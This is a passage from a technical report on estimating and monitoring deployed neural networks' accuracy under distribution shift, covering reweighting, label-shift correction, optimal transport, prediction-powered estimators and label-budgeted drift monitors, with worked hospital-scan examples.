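The check made the estimate worse on iWildCam, where the cut-off was poor because some of the 182 animal classes were missing from the reference set. Roschewitz and Glocker suggest that the check may have rejected too many inputs on PACS. They argue that a low estimate that prompts an audit is better than false reassurance. This is a good reason to use the check as an alarm, but a hospital that needs an accurate figure could still be badly misled.

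The gains may also depend on the network, since distance to the nearest training examples ranked a vision transformer's errors no better than chance in Shin and Kim's tests.

### Reweighting the reference set

The distance check treats all far inputs alike. Importance weighting tries to learn about them from whatever similar inputs the reference set contains. *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026) credits the method to Shimodaira (2000). It gives each reference input a weight equal to the ratio of its density in operation to its density in the reference data:

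w(x) = p_op(x) / p_ref(x)

θ̂ = (1/m) Σ w(xᵢ) zᵢ

Here m is the number of reference inputs, and zᵢ is 1 for a correct prediction, as before. A kind of scan that is twice as common at the hospital counts twice. If a(x) is the network's accuracy on inputs of kind x, the expected value of each term is:

E[w(x) z] = Σ p_ref(x) × [p_op(x) / p_ref(x)] × a(x) = Σ p_op(x) a(x) = θ

This requires a(x) to be the same in both settings, as it is under covariate shift. It also requires the reference data to include every kind of input that occurs in operation.

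Suppose 800 of the provider's 1,000 reference scans come from younger patients, on whom the network is 97% accurate, and 200 come from older patients, on whom it is 85% accurate. The reference accuracy is 94.6%. At the hospital, 30% of scans come from younger patients and 70% from older ones. Each younger reference scan gets a weight of 0.3/0.8 = 0.375, and each older one gets 0.7/0.2 = 3.5. The estimated accuracy at the hospital is 0.3 × 97% + 0.7 × 85% = 88.6%.

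Uneven weights make the estimate less precise. These 1,000 scans give about as much precision as 390 equally weighted ones, according to a standard approximation, (Σw)²/Σw². If only 20 of them came from older patients, each of those 20 would have a weight of 35, and the whole set would give about as much precision as 41 equally weighted scans.

If the reference set has no older patients, the method fails. Each younger scan gets a weight of 0.3, so the estimate is 0.3 × 97% = 29.1%. Testers often rescale the weights to average 1, which gives 97%, the accuracy on younger patients alone. An average weight well below 1 before rescaling can reveal the problem, because correct weights average about 1 when the reference set covers all operational inputs.

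In practice, the tester has to estimate the ratio. One way, described in *Inferential Evaluation of Surrogate-Derived Models under Covariate Shift* (2026), is to train a second classifier to tell operational inputs from reference inputs. If π(x) is the probability it gives that x is operational, and the classifier trained on m reference inputs and N operational ones, the weight is:

w(x) = (m/N) × π(x) / (1 − π(x))

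With equal numbers of each, a reference scan that looks 80% likely to come from the hospital gets a weight of 0.8/0.2 = 4.

Estimating the ratio is difficult with images. The classifier may separate the two sets perfectly by detecting noise from the hospital's scanner. All the reference scans then get weights near zero, even if the noise has no effect on the network's errors. The tester could base the ratio on a simpler quantity, such as confidence, but the network's accuracy at each confidence level would then have to be the same in both settings.

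In *Entropic Projection Alignment*, Amoukou, Albini and colleagues (2026) avoid estimating the full ratio. They keep the weights as equal as possible while matching the operational data on selected averages, such as the share of inputs in each of ten ranges of a feature. They report that their error estimates on tabular data were 30–70% better than those of earlier methods.

Matching averages also requires suitable reference data. If the hospital's patients have an average age of 72 and the oldest reference patient is 70, no weighting of the reference patients can produce that average. The method then matches the closest average it can reach and still gives an estimate. Amoukou and colleagues acknowledge that no reweighting method can be expected to work when the two settings are incompatible.

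### Correcting for changed class proportions

Under label shift, the natural weights are the ratios of the class proportions, but the hospital does not know its proportions. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) shows how to estimate these ratios from the network's predictions and its confusion matrix, which records how often the network predicts each class for inputs of each true class.

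With two classes, let s be the share of malignant scans that the network calls malignant, and f the share of benign scans that it calls malignant. Both come from the reference set. Let r be the share of all the hospital's scans that it calls malignant, and π the unknown share that are malignant. Then:

r = π s + (1 − π) f

π = (r − f) / (s − f)

θ̂ = π s + (1 − π)(1 − f)

In the earlier label-shift example, s is 80%, f is 2%, and 10% of the reference scans are malignant. If the network calls 33.2% of the hospital's scans malignant, the formula gives π = 0.312/0.78 = 40%, and therefore the correct accuracy of 90.8%.

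With more classes, the tester solves the linear equations q = Cw for w. Here qᵢ is the share of operational inputs that the network assigns to class i, Cᵢⱼ is the share of the reference set with prediction i and true class j, and wⱼ is the ratio of class j's operational share to its reference share.

Lipton and colleagues assume that the change is purely a label shift, that every operational class occurs in the reference data, and that the confusion matrix is invertible. With two classes, the last assumption means that s and f must differ. The network does not need to be accurate or calibrated, but a weak network makes the result less stable. *Adapting to Online Label Shift with Provable Guarantees* (2022) warns that inverting the matrix can amplify small errors in it. In the example, an error of 1 point in r changes π by 1.3 points. If s were 55% and f 45%, the same error would change π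 by 10 points.

The correction fails when the scans within a class change. Suppose 10% of the hospital's scans are malignant, as in the reference set, but a new scanner makes benign scans look suspicious and raises f to 28%. The network again classifies 33.2% of scans as malignant, so the estimate is still 90.8%. The true accuracy is 0.1 × 80% + 0.9 × 72% = 72.8%, 18 points below the estimate.

If the network classified only 1% of scans as malignant, π would be negative, which would mean the assumption is wrong. But a plausible value does not confirm the assumption, as the scanner example shows.

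Li, Han and Ma (2026), in *From Matrix Inversion to Constraints*, tested class weights on street images, with Singapore as the reference and Boston as the operational setting. They used the weights to build sets of possible labels that should include the correct one 90% of the time. Even with the true weights, the sets fell short of 90%. The researchers think the label-shift assumption probably did not hold, so better estimates of the class proportions would not have solved the problem.

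*Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift* (2022) proposes a broader assumption, sparse joint shift, which allows the class proportions and a few input features to change together. The hospital could have older patients and more disease, provided that scans from patients of the same age and diagnosis look the same as in the training data. A new scanner would usually violate this condition too.

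### Keeping the class mix fixed

The opposite assumption is that the inputs within each class have changed but the class proportions have not. *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (Zang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses this assumption for networks that distinguish ships and buoys from clutter (the radar echoes of waves), which changes with the state of the sea.

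Probabilistic optimal transport (POT) starts with a set of labels in the same proportions as the training data. It pairs each label with one of the network's outputs so that the average distance between them is as small as possible. The distance is the largest gap, across all classes, between the network's probability for a class and the label's value, which is 1 for its own class and 0 for the others. The average distance is the estimated error rate.

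Suppose half of the training echoes are clutter and half are targets, but a network calls nine of ten new echoes clutter, with 95% confidence in all ten predictions. Average confidence gives an estimated error rate of 5%. POT keeps the training proportions, so it has to pair five of the ten echoes with target labels. Four of those five were predicted to be clutter, and each contributes 0.95 to the sum of errors, while each of the other six echoes contributes 0.05. The estimated error rate is (6 × 0.05 + 4 × 0.95)/10 = 41%.

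Zang and colleagues prove that average confidence is the same calculation as POT, but with the network's own predictions as the labels. Those labels always have the lowest possible cost, so POT never estimates a lower error rate than average confidence does. A variant, TPOT, sets a cost threshold on the reference set and calculates the share of pairs at or above it, much as ATC does with confidence.

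They used 71 groups of recordings from one radar in Yantai, China, made over less than three days. They trained eight networks on one group each and tested each on the other 70. The table gives the average error in points, with equal weight for each range of true error rates, so severe failures count heavily even if they are rare.

| Method | Two classes | Five classes |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 32.17 | 38.28 |
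| Reweighting by confidence | 31.97 | 36.03 |
| DoC | 31.45 | 35.11 |
| ATC | 27.09 | 31.82 |
| POT | 3.76 | 9.51 |
| TPOT | 2.17 | 6.20 |

Reweighting the reference set by confidence barely helped, probably because predictions made with the same confidence were wrong much more often in unfamiliar sea conditions.

These gains are large, but the radar and the kinds of target stayed the same in the test, and Zang and colleagues assume that the class proportions did not vary substantially. The results therefore do not show how POT performs when the class proportions change.

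The hospital's 33.2% of malignant predictions shows the risk of choosing the wrong assumption. If the network is fully confident in every prediction, POT has to change 23.2% of the labels to get back to 10% malignant, so it estimates an accuracy of 76.8%:

| What changed at the hospital | True accuracy | Label-shift correction | POT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% of scans are malignant | 90.8% | 90.8% | 76.8% |
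| A new scanner makes benign scans look suspicious | 72.8% | 90.8% | 76.8% |

POT's estimate is still 4 points too high in the second row because some errors cancel in the totals. When the network labels one malignant scan benign and one benign scan malignant, the proportions of predicted classes do not change.

POT closely resembles COT, an earlier method that Roschewitz and Glocker compared with their distance check. On tissue slides from other hospitals, COT's average error was 3.07 points, while ATC's was 6.86. But on another set of tissue images from different sites, COT's average error was 9.90 points, compared with 2.67 for ATC. A different mix of tissue types could explain COT's larger error there.

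### Population changes and faulty data

A fault in the data can look like a change in the population. Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, illustrate this with a model that predicts which customers will cancel a music service. Customers who listen less are more likely to cancel. If a software fault sets the listening figures of half the customers to zero, recorded listening falls, but customers are no more likely to cancel than before.

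Importance weighting would then give more weight to reference customers who really had stopped listening, and who cancel more often. Leest and colleagues compared it with a method based on optimal transport that makes the opposite assumption, that customers' behaviour is unchanged and only the recorded data have shifted. (Unlike POT, it matches inputs rather than class probabilities.) They measured the error in estimating F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines the share of cancellations found with the share of predicted cancellations that are real:

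| What changed | Assume no change in F1 | Importance weighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers listened less | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Half the listening figures became zero | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

When both changes occurred, each method did worse than assuming that F1 had stayed the same.

Counterfactual model testing reproduces a data fault and a population change separately on labelled reference data. The tester first finds the fault in the system's logs and applies it to the reference records, for example by deleting the same fields at the same rate. The tester then reweights these records to match the current population, using only variables that the fault did not affect. The estimate is the model's accuracy on the altered, reweighted records.

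The table shows the average errors in estimating accuracy, in percentage points, when the researchers made some data go missing:

| Data | Reference accuracy | Importance weighting | Optimal transport | Both changes reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twelve public datasets | 3.38 | 2.55 | 5.79 | 1.70 |
| Cancellations | 13.45 | 4.87 | 6.27 | 2.95 |
| Loan defaults | 6.71 | 1.80 | 1.61 | 1.46 |

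For F1 on loan defaults, reusing the reference score gave a slightly better estimate than reproducing both changes. The models used tabular data, and only some were neural networks. Leest and colleagues also simulated the faults and gave the method information about which ones were present. In a further test with four faults at once, the estimates improved as the method had information about more of them.

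The reweighting step still needs reference data that cover the current population. It also assumes that customers who match on the chosen variables behave as before. In a simulated twelve-week trial, the method missed a sharp fall in performance in week 8, when the cancellation rate nearly doubled. The fall also occurred without the added faults, and the researchers could not identify its cause.

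### Testing for a fall in accuracy

A hospital may only need to know whether a network's accuracy has fallen too far. *Suitability Filter* (Pouget, Yaghini and colleagues, 2025) tests whether accuracy in operation is within a chosen margin m of the accuracy on labelled test data. The method first trains a logistic regression model on separate labelled data from the original source. This model uses 12 measures of the network's output, including confidence, to predict the probability that each of the network's predictions is correct.

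The filter averages these probabilities over the test data and over the hospital's scans. It then uses a one-sided t-test to test the hypothesis that the hospital's average is more than m below the test-data average. If the hypothesis is rejected, the filter returns "suitable". Otherwise it returns "inconclusive", which could mean that accuracy has fallen or that the hospital has too few scans.

At a 5% significance level, the filter should wrongly return "suitable" at most 5% of the time. This guarantee assumes that the tester knows how far the average probability differs from the true accuracy on both the test data and the hospital's scans. If these differences are δ_test and δ_op, the filter has to use an adjusted margin:

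m′ = m + δ_test − δ_op

Suppose the network's accuracy is 96% on the test data and 90% at the hospital, and the hospital allows a fall of 3 points. The average probability matches the accuracy on the test data, at 96%, but is 95% at the hospital. Without the adjustment, the apparent fall is only 1 point, so the filter returns "suitable" if there are enough scans. Collecting more unlabelled scans makes this wrong answer more likely. With the adjustment, m′ is 3 + 0 − 5 = −2, so the hospital's average would have to be at least 98%, and the filter does not approve the network.

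The hospital needs labels to find δ_op, and Pouget and colleagues suggest collecting a small labelled sample from time to time. With 100 labels and an accuracy of 90%, the standard error from sampling alone is about 3 percentage points, which is as large as the margin.

The filter was tested on satellite images, microscope images and online comments, with m set to zero and no adjustment. On satellite images from later years or other regions, it was right 91.9% of the time, with a false positive rate of 1.8%. It never approved a network whose accuracy had fallen by more than 3 points.

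That last result comes from nearly 29,000 comparisons, but these reuse the same 46 sets of satellite images and three networks, so they are much weaker evidence than that many independent comparisons would be. The researchers designed the filter for covariate shift and state that it does not address label shift.

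## Combining labelled samples with automatic estimates as inputs drift

A label-free score covers every operational input but may be biased. A hospital that also has a random labelled sample, which is small but unbiased, can use it to measure the score's bias and then subtract that bias. This correction works for the pool that the sample came from, but later scans need further labels, and the hospital has to decide when to pay for them.

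### The prediction-powered estimator

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, combine the two sources by adding a correction to the average score. Let s(x) be an automatic score between 0 and 1 for how likely the network is to be right on input x, such as its confidence. As before, z is 1 for a correct prediction and 0 for a misprediction. The estimate is:

θ̂ = (1/N) Σ s(xᵢ) + (1/n) Σ [zⱼ − s(xⱼ)]

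The first sum runs over all N operational inputs, and the second over the n labelled ones.

Suppose the score averages 0.92 over all the hospital's scans and 0.93 over the labelled sample, where the network's true accuracy is 0.85. The score is 8 points too high on the sample, so the estimate is 0.92 + (0.85 − 0.93) = 0.84. This is a point below the accuracy on the labelled scans because their higher average score suggests that they were slightly easier than the rest.

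A biased score does not bias the result. In a random sample, the score's expected average equals its average over the pool, s̄, so the two cancel:

E[θ̂] = s̄ + θ − s̄ = θ

If the score were 5 points higher on every scan, the first term would rise by 5 points and the correction would fall by 5, so the estimate would stay the same. Survey statisticians call this method the difference estimator.

The cancellation requires the labelled inputs to be a random sample of the operational inputs. If the hospital took the labelled inputs from the provider's reference set instead and used confidence as the score, the formula would become c̄_op + (a_ref − c̄_ref). This is the difference-of-confidences estimate, which is wrong whenever the network's overconfidence differs between the two settings.

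### When the score saves labels

If the pool is much larger than the sample, the variance is approximately:

Var(θ̂) ≈ Var(z − s)/n = [Var(z) + Var(s) − 2 Cov(z, s)]/n

The estimate from simple random sampling has variance Var(z)/n, so using the score reduces the number of labels needed only if the score's covariance with correctness is more than half the score's own variance. A constant score makes no difference, and a score that varies but is unrelated to correctness makes the estimate less precise.

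Even an accurate score may reduce the variance only a little. In the earlier example with groups at 99%, 90% and 60% accuracy, suppose each scan's score equals its group's true accuracy. The variance ratio is then 0.75, the same as for stratified sampling in proportion to group size.

To avoid losing precision with a poor score, the tester can give it a weight λ:

θ̂ = labelled accuracy + λ × (score's average over the pool − its average over the sample)

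A weight of 0 ignores the score, and a weight of 1 gives the original formula. The best weight for a large pool is Cov(z, s)/Var(s). With this weight, the variance is 1 − ρ² times the variance at weight 0, where ρ is the correlation between the score s and correctness z.

A second network can provide a score, which is 1 if it agrees with the hospital's network and 0 if it does not. Suppose both networks are 95% accurate and there are two classes:

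| | Independent errors | Half of the errors shared |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement between the networks | 90.5% | 95.0% |
| Error if agreement replaces labels | 4.5 points too low | 0 |
| Variance ratio with λ = 1 | 1.01 | 1.05 |
| Variance ratio with the best λ (about 0.5) | 0.55 | 0.78 |

The network with independent errors gives a biased label-free estimate but saves more labels. A score's bias therefore matters little once there are labels to correct it.

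These savings have a limit when language models judge other models' answers as right or wrong. In *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) proved that if the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no unbiased method can cut the number of expert labels needed by more than half. In their experiments, larger savings occurred only when leading models judged much weaker ones.

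The tester also has to estimate λ from the same few labels. Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025) showed in *No Free Lunch* that when λ is estimated this way and the data are normally distributed, the score helps only if its correlation with the true values exceeds 1/√(n − 2), which is 0.24 for 20 labels and 0.07 for 200. Using the same labels to set λ and to estimate accuracy also introduces a small bias and makes confidence intervals too narrow. In a test on protein data with 20 labels, these intervals contained the true value only 87% of the time.

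The remedy is to split the labels in half, use each half to set λ for the other, and average the two results. This keeps the estimate unbiased. If the score is pure noise, the variance is multiplied by 1 + 2/(n − 2), an increase of only about 1% with 200 labels, so trying a score carries little risk at that sample size.

### Prediction-Powered Active Testing

The estimators above use simple random samples. *Prediction-Powered Active Testing* (Ashouritaklimi, Kilian and colleagues, 2026) combines the correction with weighted sampling. Its method, PPAT, draws inputs one at a time and can change the selection probabilities after each label.

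PPAT estimates an average loss, which for classifiers can be the failure rate. Let y be 1 for a misprediction, and let g be 1 if a second model disagrees with the network's prediction. The average of g over the whole pool is ḡ. The estimate is:

φ̂ = (1/n) Σ vₖ [yₖ − λ(gₖ − ḡ)]

vₖ = 1 + (N − n)/(N − k) × [1/((N − k + 1) qₖ) − 1]

Here qₖ is the probability that draw k would select the input it did. If every remaining input is equally likely to be drawn, vₖ is 1. Inputs that are more likely to be drawn get less weight, as in the Hansen-Hurwitz estimator. With λ = 0, the formula reduces to LURE, the estimator from earlier work on active testing.

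Both methods use another model, the surrogate, to predict how likely each possible label is. Active testing favours inputs with a high expected loss. PPAT favours inputs for which the term in square brackets is likely to be far from zero, because these contribute most to the variance. The difference is large when the second model has already flagged an error. In the table below, λ is 1 and the second model disagrees with the network on 8% of the pool:

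| Second model | Surrogate's chance of a misprediction | Relative chance in active testing | Relative chance in PPAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees | 1% | 0.10 | 0.13 |
| Disagrees | 50% | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| Disagrees | 99% | 0.99 | 0.12 |

PPAT rarely selects the last kind of scan because the average ḡ already includes it as a failure. It mostly selects scans to label where the second model may be wrong. Ordinary active testing may therefore be more useful to a hospital that also wants failures for retraining.

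For any fixed λ, PPAT is unbiased however poor the second model and the surrogate are, provided that every remaining input has some chance of being selected. The software ensures this by making a small share of its draws at random. Estimating λ from the labels during the test introduces a bias that shrinks to zero as the number of labels grows. The confidence intervals are valid only for large samples.

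Ashouritaklimi and colleagues compared the methods using 500 labels on four tabular datasets and two image datasets, CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, repeating each test 1,000 times. PPAT generally had a lower median squared error than random sampling and active testing, but on Tiny-ImageNet with λ = 1 it only matched random sampling. PPAT also did better than a version that used the same correction with randomly chosen inputs, so the selection rule contributed to the gain.

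Random sampling beat ordinary active testing on both image datasets. Ashouritaklimi and colleagues suggest that the surrogate predicted the losses poorly, which made the weights too uneven. The same problem affected several DeepSample designs.

The results favour PPAT, but the median does not reflect rare, large estimation errors, which are the main danger of uneven weights. The tests used ordinary test sets and measured squared error and cross-entropy, a loss based on class probabilities, rather than accuracy. PPAT would remain unbiased on shifted data, but it would save fewer labels if the second model failed on the same unfamiliar inputs as the network being tested.

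### Evaluating several models together

A hospital that is choosing among several networks can learn something from all of their outputs at once. Shanmugam, Sadhuka and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating multiple models using labeled and unlabeled data*, propose a method called SSME:

1. Record the class probabilities that every network gives each scan, labelled or not.
2. Fit a mixture model, which describes the probabilities as coming from overlapping groups, one for each true class. The few labelled scans show which group belongs to which class.
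3. Use the model to calculate how likely each unlabelled scan is to be benign or malignant.
4. Draw labels at random with those probabilities, calculate each network's accuracy, and average over many draws.

Tests of SSME used medical records, online comments, molecules and text, with 20 to 100 labels and 1,000 unlabelled examples. Its average error was 5.1 times smaller than that of estimates from the labelled examples alone, and 2.4 times smaller than that of the next best method. Since the error of an estimate from a random sample falls with the square root of the sample's size, matching SSME with labelled examples alone would take roughly 26 times as many labels.

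That is far more than the factor of two in Dorner and colleagues' theorem, which covers only unbiased methods. SSME is not guaranteed to be unbiased. It assumes that labelled and unlabelled inputs come from the same distribution, which random sampling ensures, but it also assumes that the groups it finds in the networks' outputs correspond to the true classes. The supporting theory assumes two equally common classes whose scores follow normal distributions.

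Suppose that 5% of the hospital's scans are malignant but every network confidently calls them benign. The networks' outputs for these scans look like their outputs for benign ones, so SSME would probably count most of them as benign and overestimate every network's accuracy. One such scan among 20 labelled ones would have little influence on SSME's estimate when there are 1,000 unlabelled scans. The same labelled scan would lower the prediction-powered estimate by about 5 points, a correction that is noisy but right on average.

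### The DAIC cycle

All of these methods estimate accuracy on the current pool, and next month's scans may differ. Guerriero, Pietrantuono and Russo (2023), in *Iterative Assessment and Improvement of DNN Operational Accuracy*, propose a cycle called DAIC that runs a cheap automatic check all the time and pays for labels only when the check suggests a problem:

1. Train the network, measure its accuracy on held-out labelled data, and put it into use.
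2. Have the automatic check mark each operational prediction as a pass or a fail. The share of passes is the predicted accuracy.
3. If the predicted accuracy is more than 5 points below the held-out accuracy, or below 80%, draw a sample with DeepEST and have people label it.
4. Add the labelled inputs to the training and held-out data, retrain the network, and start again.

The preliminary experiment ran for eight cycles, each with 1,000 operational images of handwritten digits, and used 500 labels whenever the check triggered sampling. From the fourth cycle on, Guerriero and colleagues swapped the labels of twos and sevens in the operational data. They call this label shift, but in this report's terms it is concept shift, because the correct label for a given image changed.

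The experiments used two automatic checks, SelfChecker and DNN-OS. SelfChecker uses only what the network learned in training, while DNN-OS also uses rules about the setting. The assumed setting is that users enter digits on three forms: one for 0, 3, 6, 8 and 9, one for 1, 4 and 7, and one for 2 and 5. If the network predicts a digit that does not belong on the form, DNN-OS counts the prediction as a failure.

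| Cycle | Actual accuracy (SelfChecker runs) | SelfChecker's estimate | Actual accuracy (DNN-OS runs) | DNN-OS's estimate | DeepEST's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 86.0% | 87.9% | 86.0% | 82.5% | not triggered |
| 4 (labels swapped) | 70.0% | 86.8% | 70.0% | 67.8% | 71.3% |
| 5 | 69.8% | 86.1% | 72.6% | 69.3% | 71.9% |
| 6 | 70.7% | 86.6% | 78.1% | 72.5% | 78.4% |
| 7 | 69.5% | 86.4% | 88.8% | 85.0% | not triggered |
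| 8 | 69.2% | 86.7% | 89.4% | 85.1% | not triggered |

With DNN-OS, the cycle detected the drop at once, and retraining raised accuracy above its original level. This required labelling 1,500 images, half the total in those three cycles. With SelfChecker, accuracy stayed near 70% for five cycles, and nobody labelled any images.

### Shifts that trigger no labels

DAIC's weakness is that the labels depend on the check. DeepEST would have revealed the drop in either case, but with SelfChecker it never ran. The images looked the same as before, so a check based on the training data could not detect that their labels had changed.

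DNN-OS succeeded because twos and sevens belong on different forms. The network still read a two as a two, but the image now arrived on the form for sevens. The rule would not have detected a swap between digits that share a form, which includes all three swaps in Li and colleagues' earlier experiments (8 and 0, 7 and 1, 9 and 3). Rules about the setting can detect shifts that the network's own signals do not reveal, but only if those shifts break a rule.

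A simple safeguard would be to label a few random inputs in every cycle, whatever the check shows. At 86% accuracy, 50 random labels give a standard error of about 5 percentage points, so a fall to 70% would usually stand out but a fall of 3 points would not.

Cao (2026) analyses this trade-off in *The First-Order Value of Free Covariates in Budgeted Risk Monitoring*. In Cao's setting, only labels can raise an alarm, but a monitor can use either a change in the inputs or the record of past labels to decide when to label intensively. A hybrid monitor uses both.

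Suppose the hospital tolerates an error rate of τ = 10% and the rate rises to r = 14%. The evidence from each label is worth, on average:

h = r log(r/τ) + (1 − r) log((1 − r)/(1 − τ)) = 0.008

Raising an alarm takes about log(A)/h labels, where A sets the protection against false alarms. With A = 1,000,000, the chance of a false alarm in the first 10,000 scans is at most 1%, and detection takes roughly 1,700 labels. Collecting that many would take 170,000 scans if the monitor labelled a steady 1% of them, so it has to label much more often once there are signs of a problem.

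A monitor that relies on past labels also has no evidence of a problem until its next label arrives. Cao proves that this wait adds at least about 1/b scans to the worst-case delay, where b is the share of scans labelled in normal conditions. A change in the inputs can trigger labelling sooner.

Cao tested the monitors on models that predict income and travel time from US census data. These were decision-tree models, not neural networks, but the monitors use only inputs and errors. When a harmful change also altered the inputs, the input trigger was several times faster than the label-based rules. Cao then raised the error rate without changing the inputs, and counted the runs out of 500 in which each monitor raised no alarm within 200,000 inputs:

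| Task and normal labelling rate | Input trigger | Past labels | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, 1% | 153 | 0 | 0 |
| Income, 0.2% | 458 | 0 | 4 |
| Travel time, 1% | 411 | 0 | 0 |
| Travel time, 0.2% | 500 | 2 | 49 |

The input trigger has the same weakness as DAIC with SelfChecker. The hybrid monitor largely fixes this weakness, but in most of these tests it took about twice as long as using past labels alone.

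Harmless changes also lead to many label requests. When the income model moved from California to Washington, DC, its error rate fell from 17.1% to 14.9%, but the input trigger still requested more than 99% of the labels. Labelling stays within budget only while conditions are normal. A hospital that installs a new scanner could therefore use up its labelling budget even if the network works well on the new images.

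### Monitoring with a few labels at a time

Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, label some inputs at every step, so they don't need a trigger. They calculate a prediction-powered estimate of the error rate at each step and average these estimates over time. The monitor raises an alarm when a lower confidence bound on this running average exceeds an upper bound on the original error rate by more than a chosen tolerance.

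The chance of ever raising a false alarm stays below a limit that the tester sets. This guarantee requires a bounded loss, independent data and at least one randomly chosen label per step. It holds for any kind of shift and any quality of automatic score, though a better score makes detection faster.

In one experiment, the noise added to CIFAR-10 photographs gradually increased, and each step supplied one labelled and 15 unlabelled images. The running error rate passed the tolerance at step 600. The monitor that combined both kinds of image raised its alarm at about step 760, compared with 800 for a monitor that used only the labelled ones. A monitor that used no labels never raised an alarm. The gain over labels alone was modest, and the default limit on false alarms was generous, at 25%.

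The running average also makes the monitor slow to detect a late change. Suppose the error rate is 5% for 1,000 steps and then jumps to 20%, and the hospital tolerates an increase of 5 points. The true running average does not reach 10% until 500 steps after the jump, so even a monitor with perfect information would take that long to raise an alarm.

The label-free monitor in this comparison, from *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2025), treats uncertain predictions as likely errors. Its false-alarm guarantee requires that the share of uncertain but correct predictions exceed its original level by no more than the current share of confident errors. Confident errors make this condition easier to meet but also make an alarm less likely, so the guarantee can hold while the monitor misses a serious failure.

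*Incremental Uncertainty-aware Performance Monitoring with Active Labeling Intervention* (Koebler, Decker and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for slow changes. It matches each new batch of inputs to the previous one and passes the original labels along the chain. When the matched labels conflict too often, it requests new labels for the most uncertain inputs. The method requires similar inputs in consecutive batches to have similar labels, and its possible error grows with every step. If the labels for images of twos and sevens were swapped between batches, the method would match each image to a similar earlier one and pass on the old label. It would detect no conflict, so it would not request new labels.

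Late labels delay every monitor that depends on them because, as *Drift-to-Action Controllers* (2026) points out, nobody can calculate a loss before its label arrives. Late labels can also bias the sample. If a hospital confirms benign scans within a week but malignant ones only after a month, the labels available for recent scans come mostly from benign cases. The hospital can avoid this bias by waiting for every label in a week's random sample before using any of them, but any alarm will then come later.
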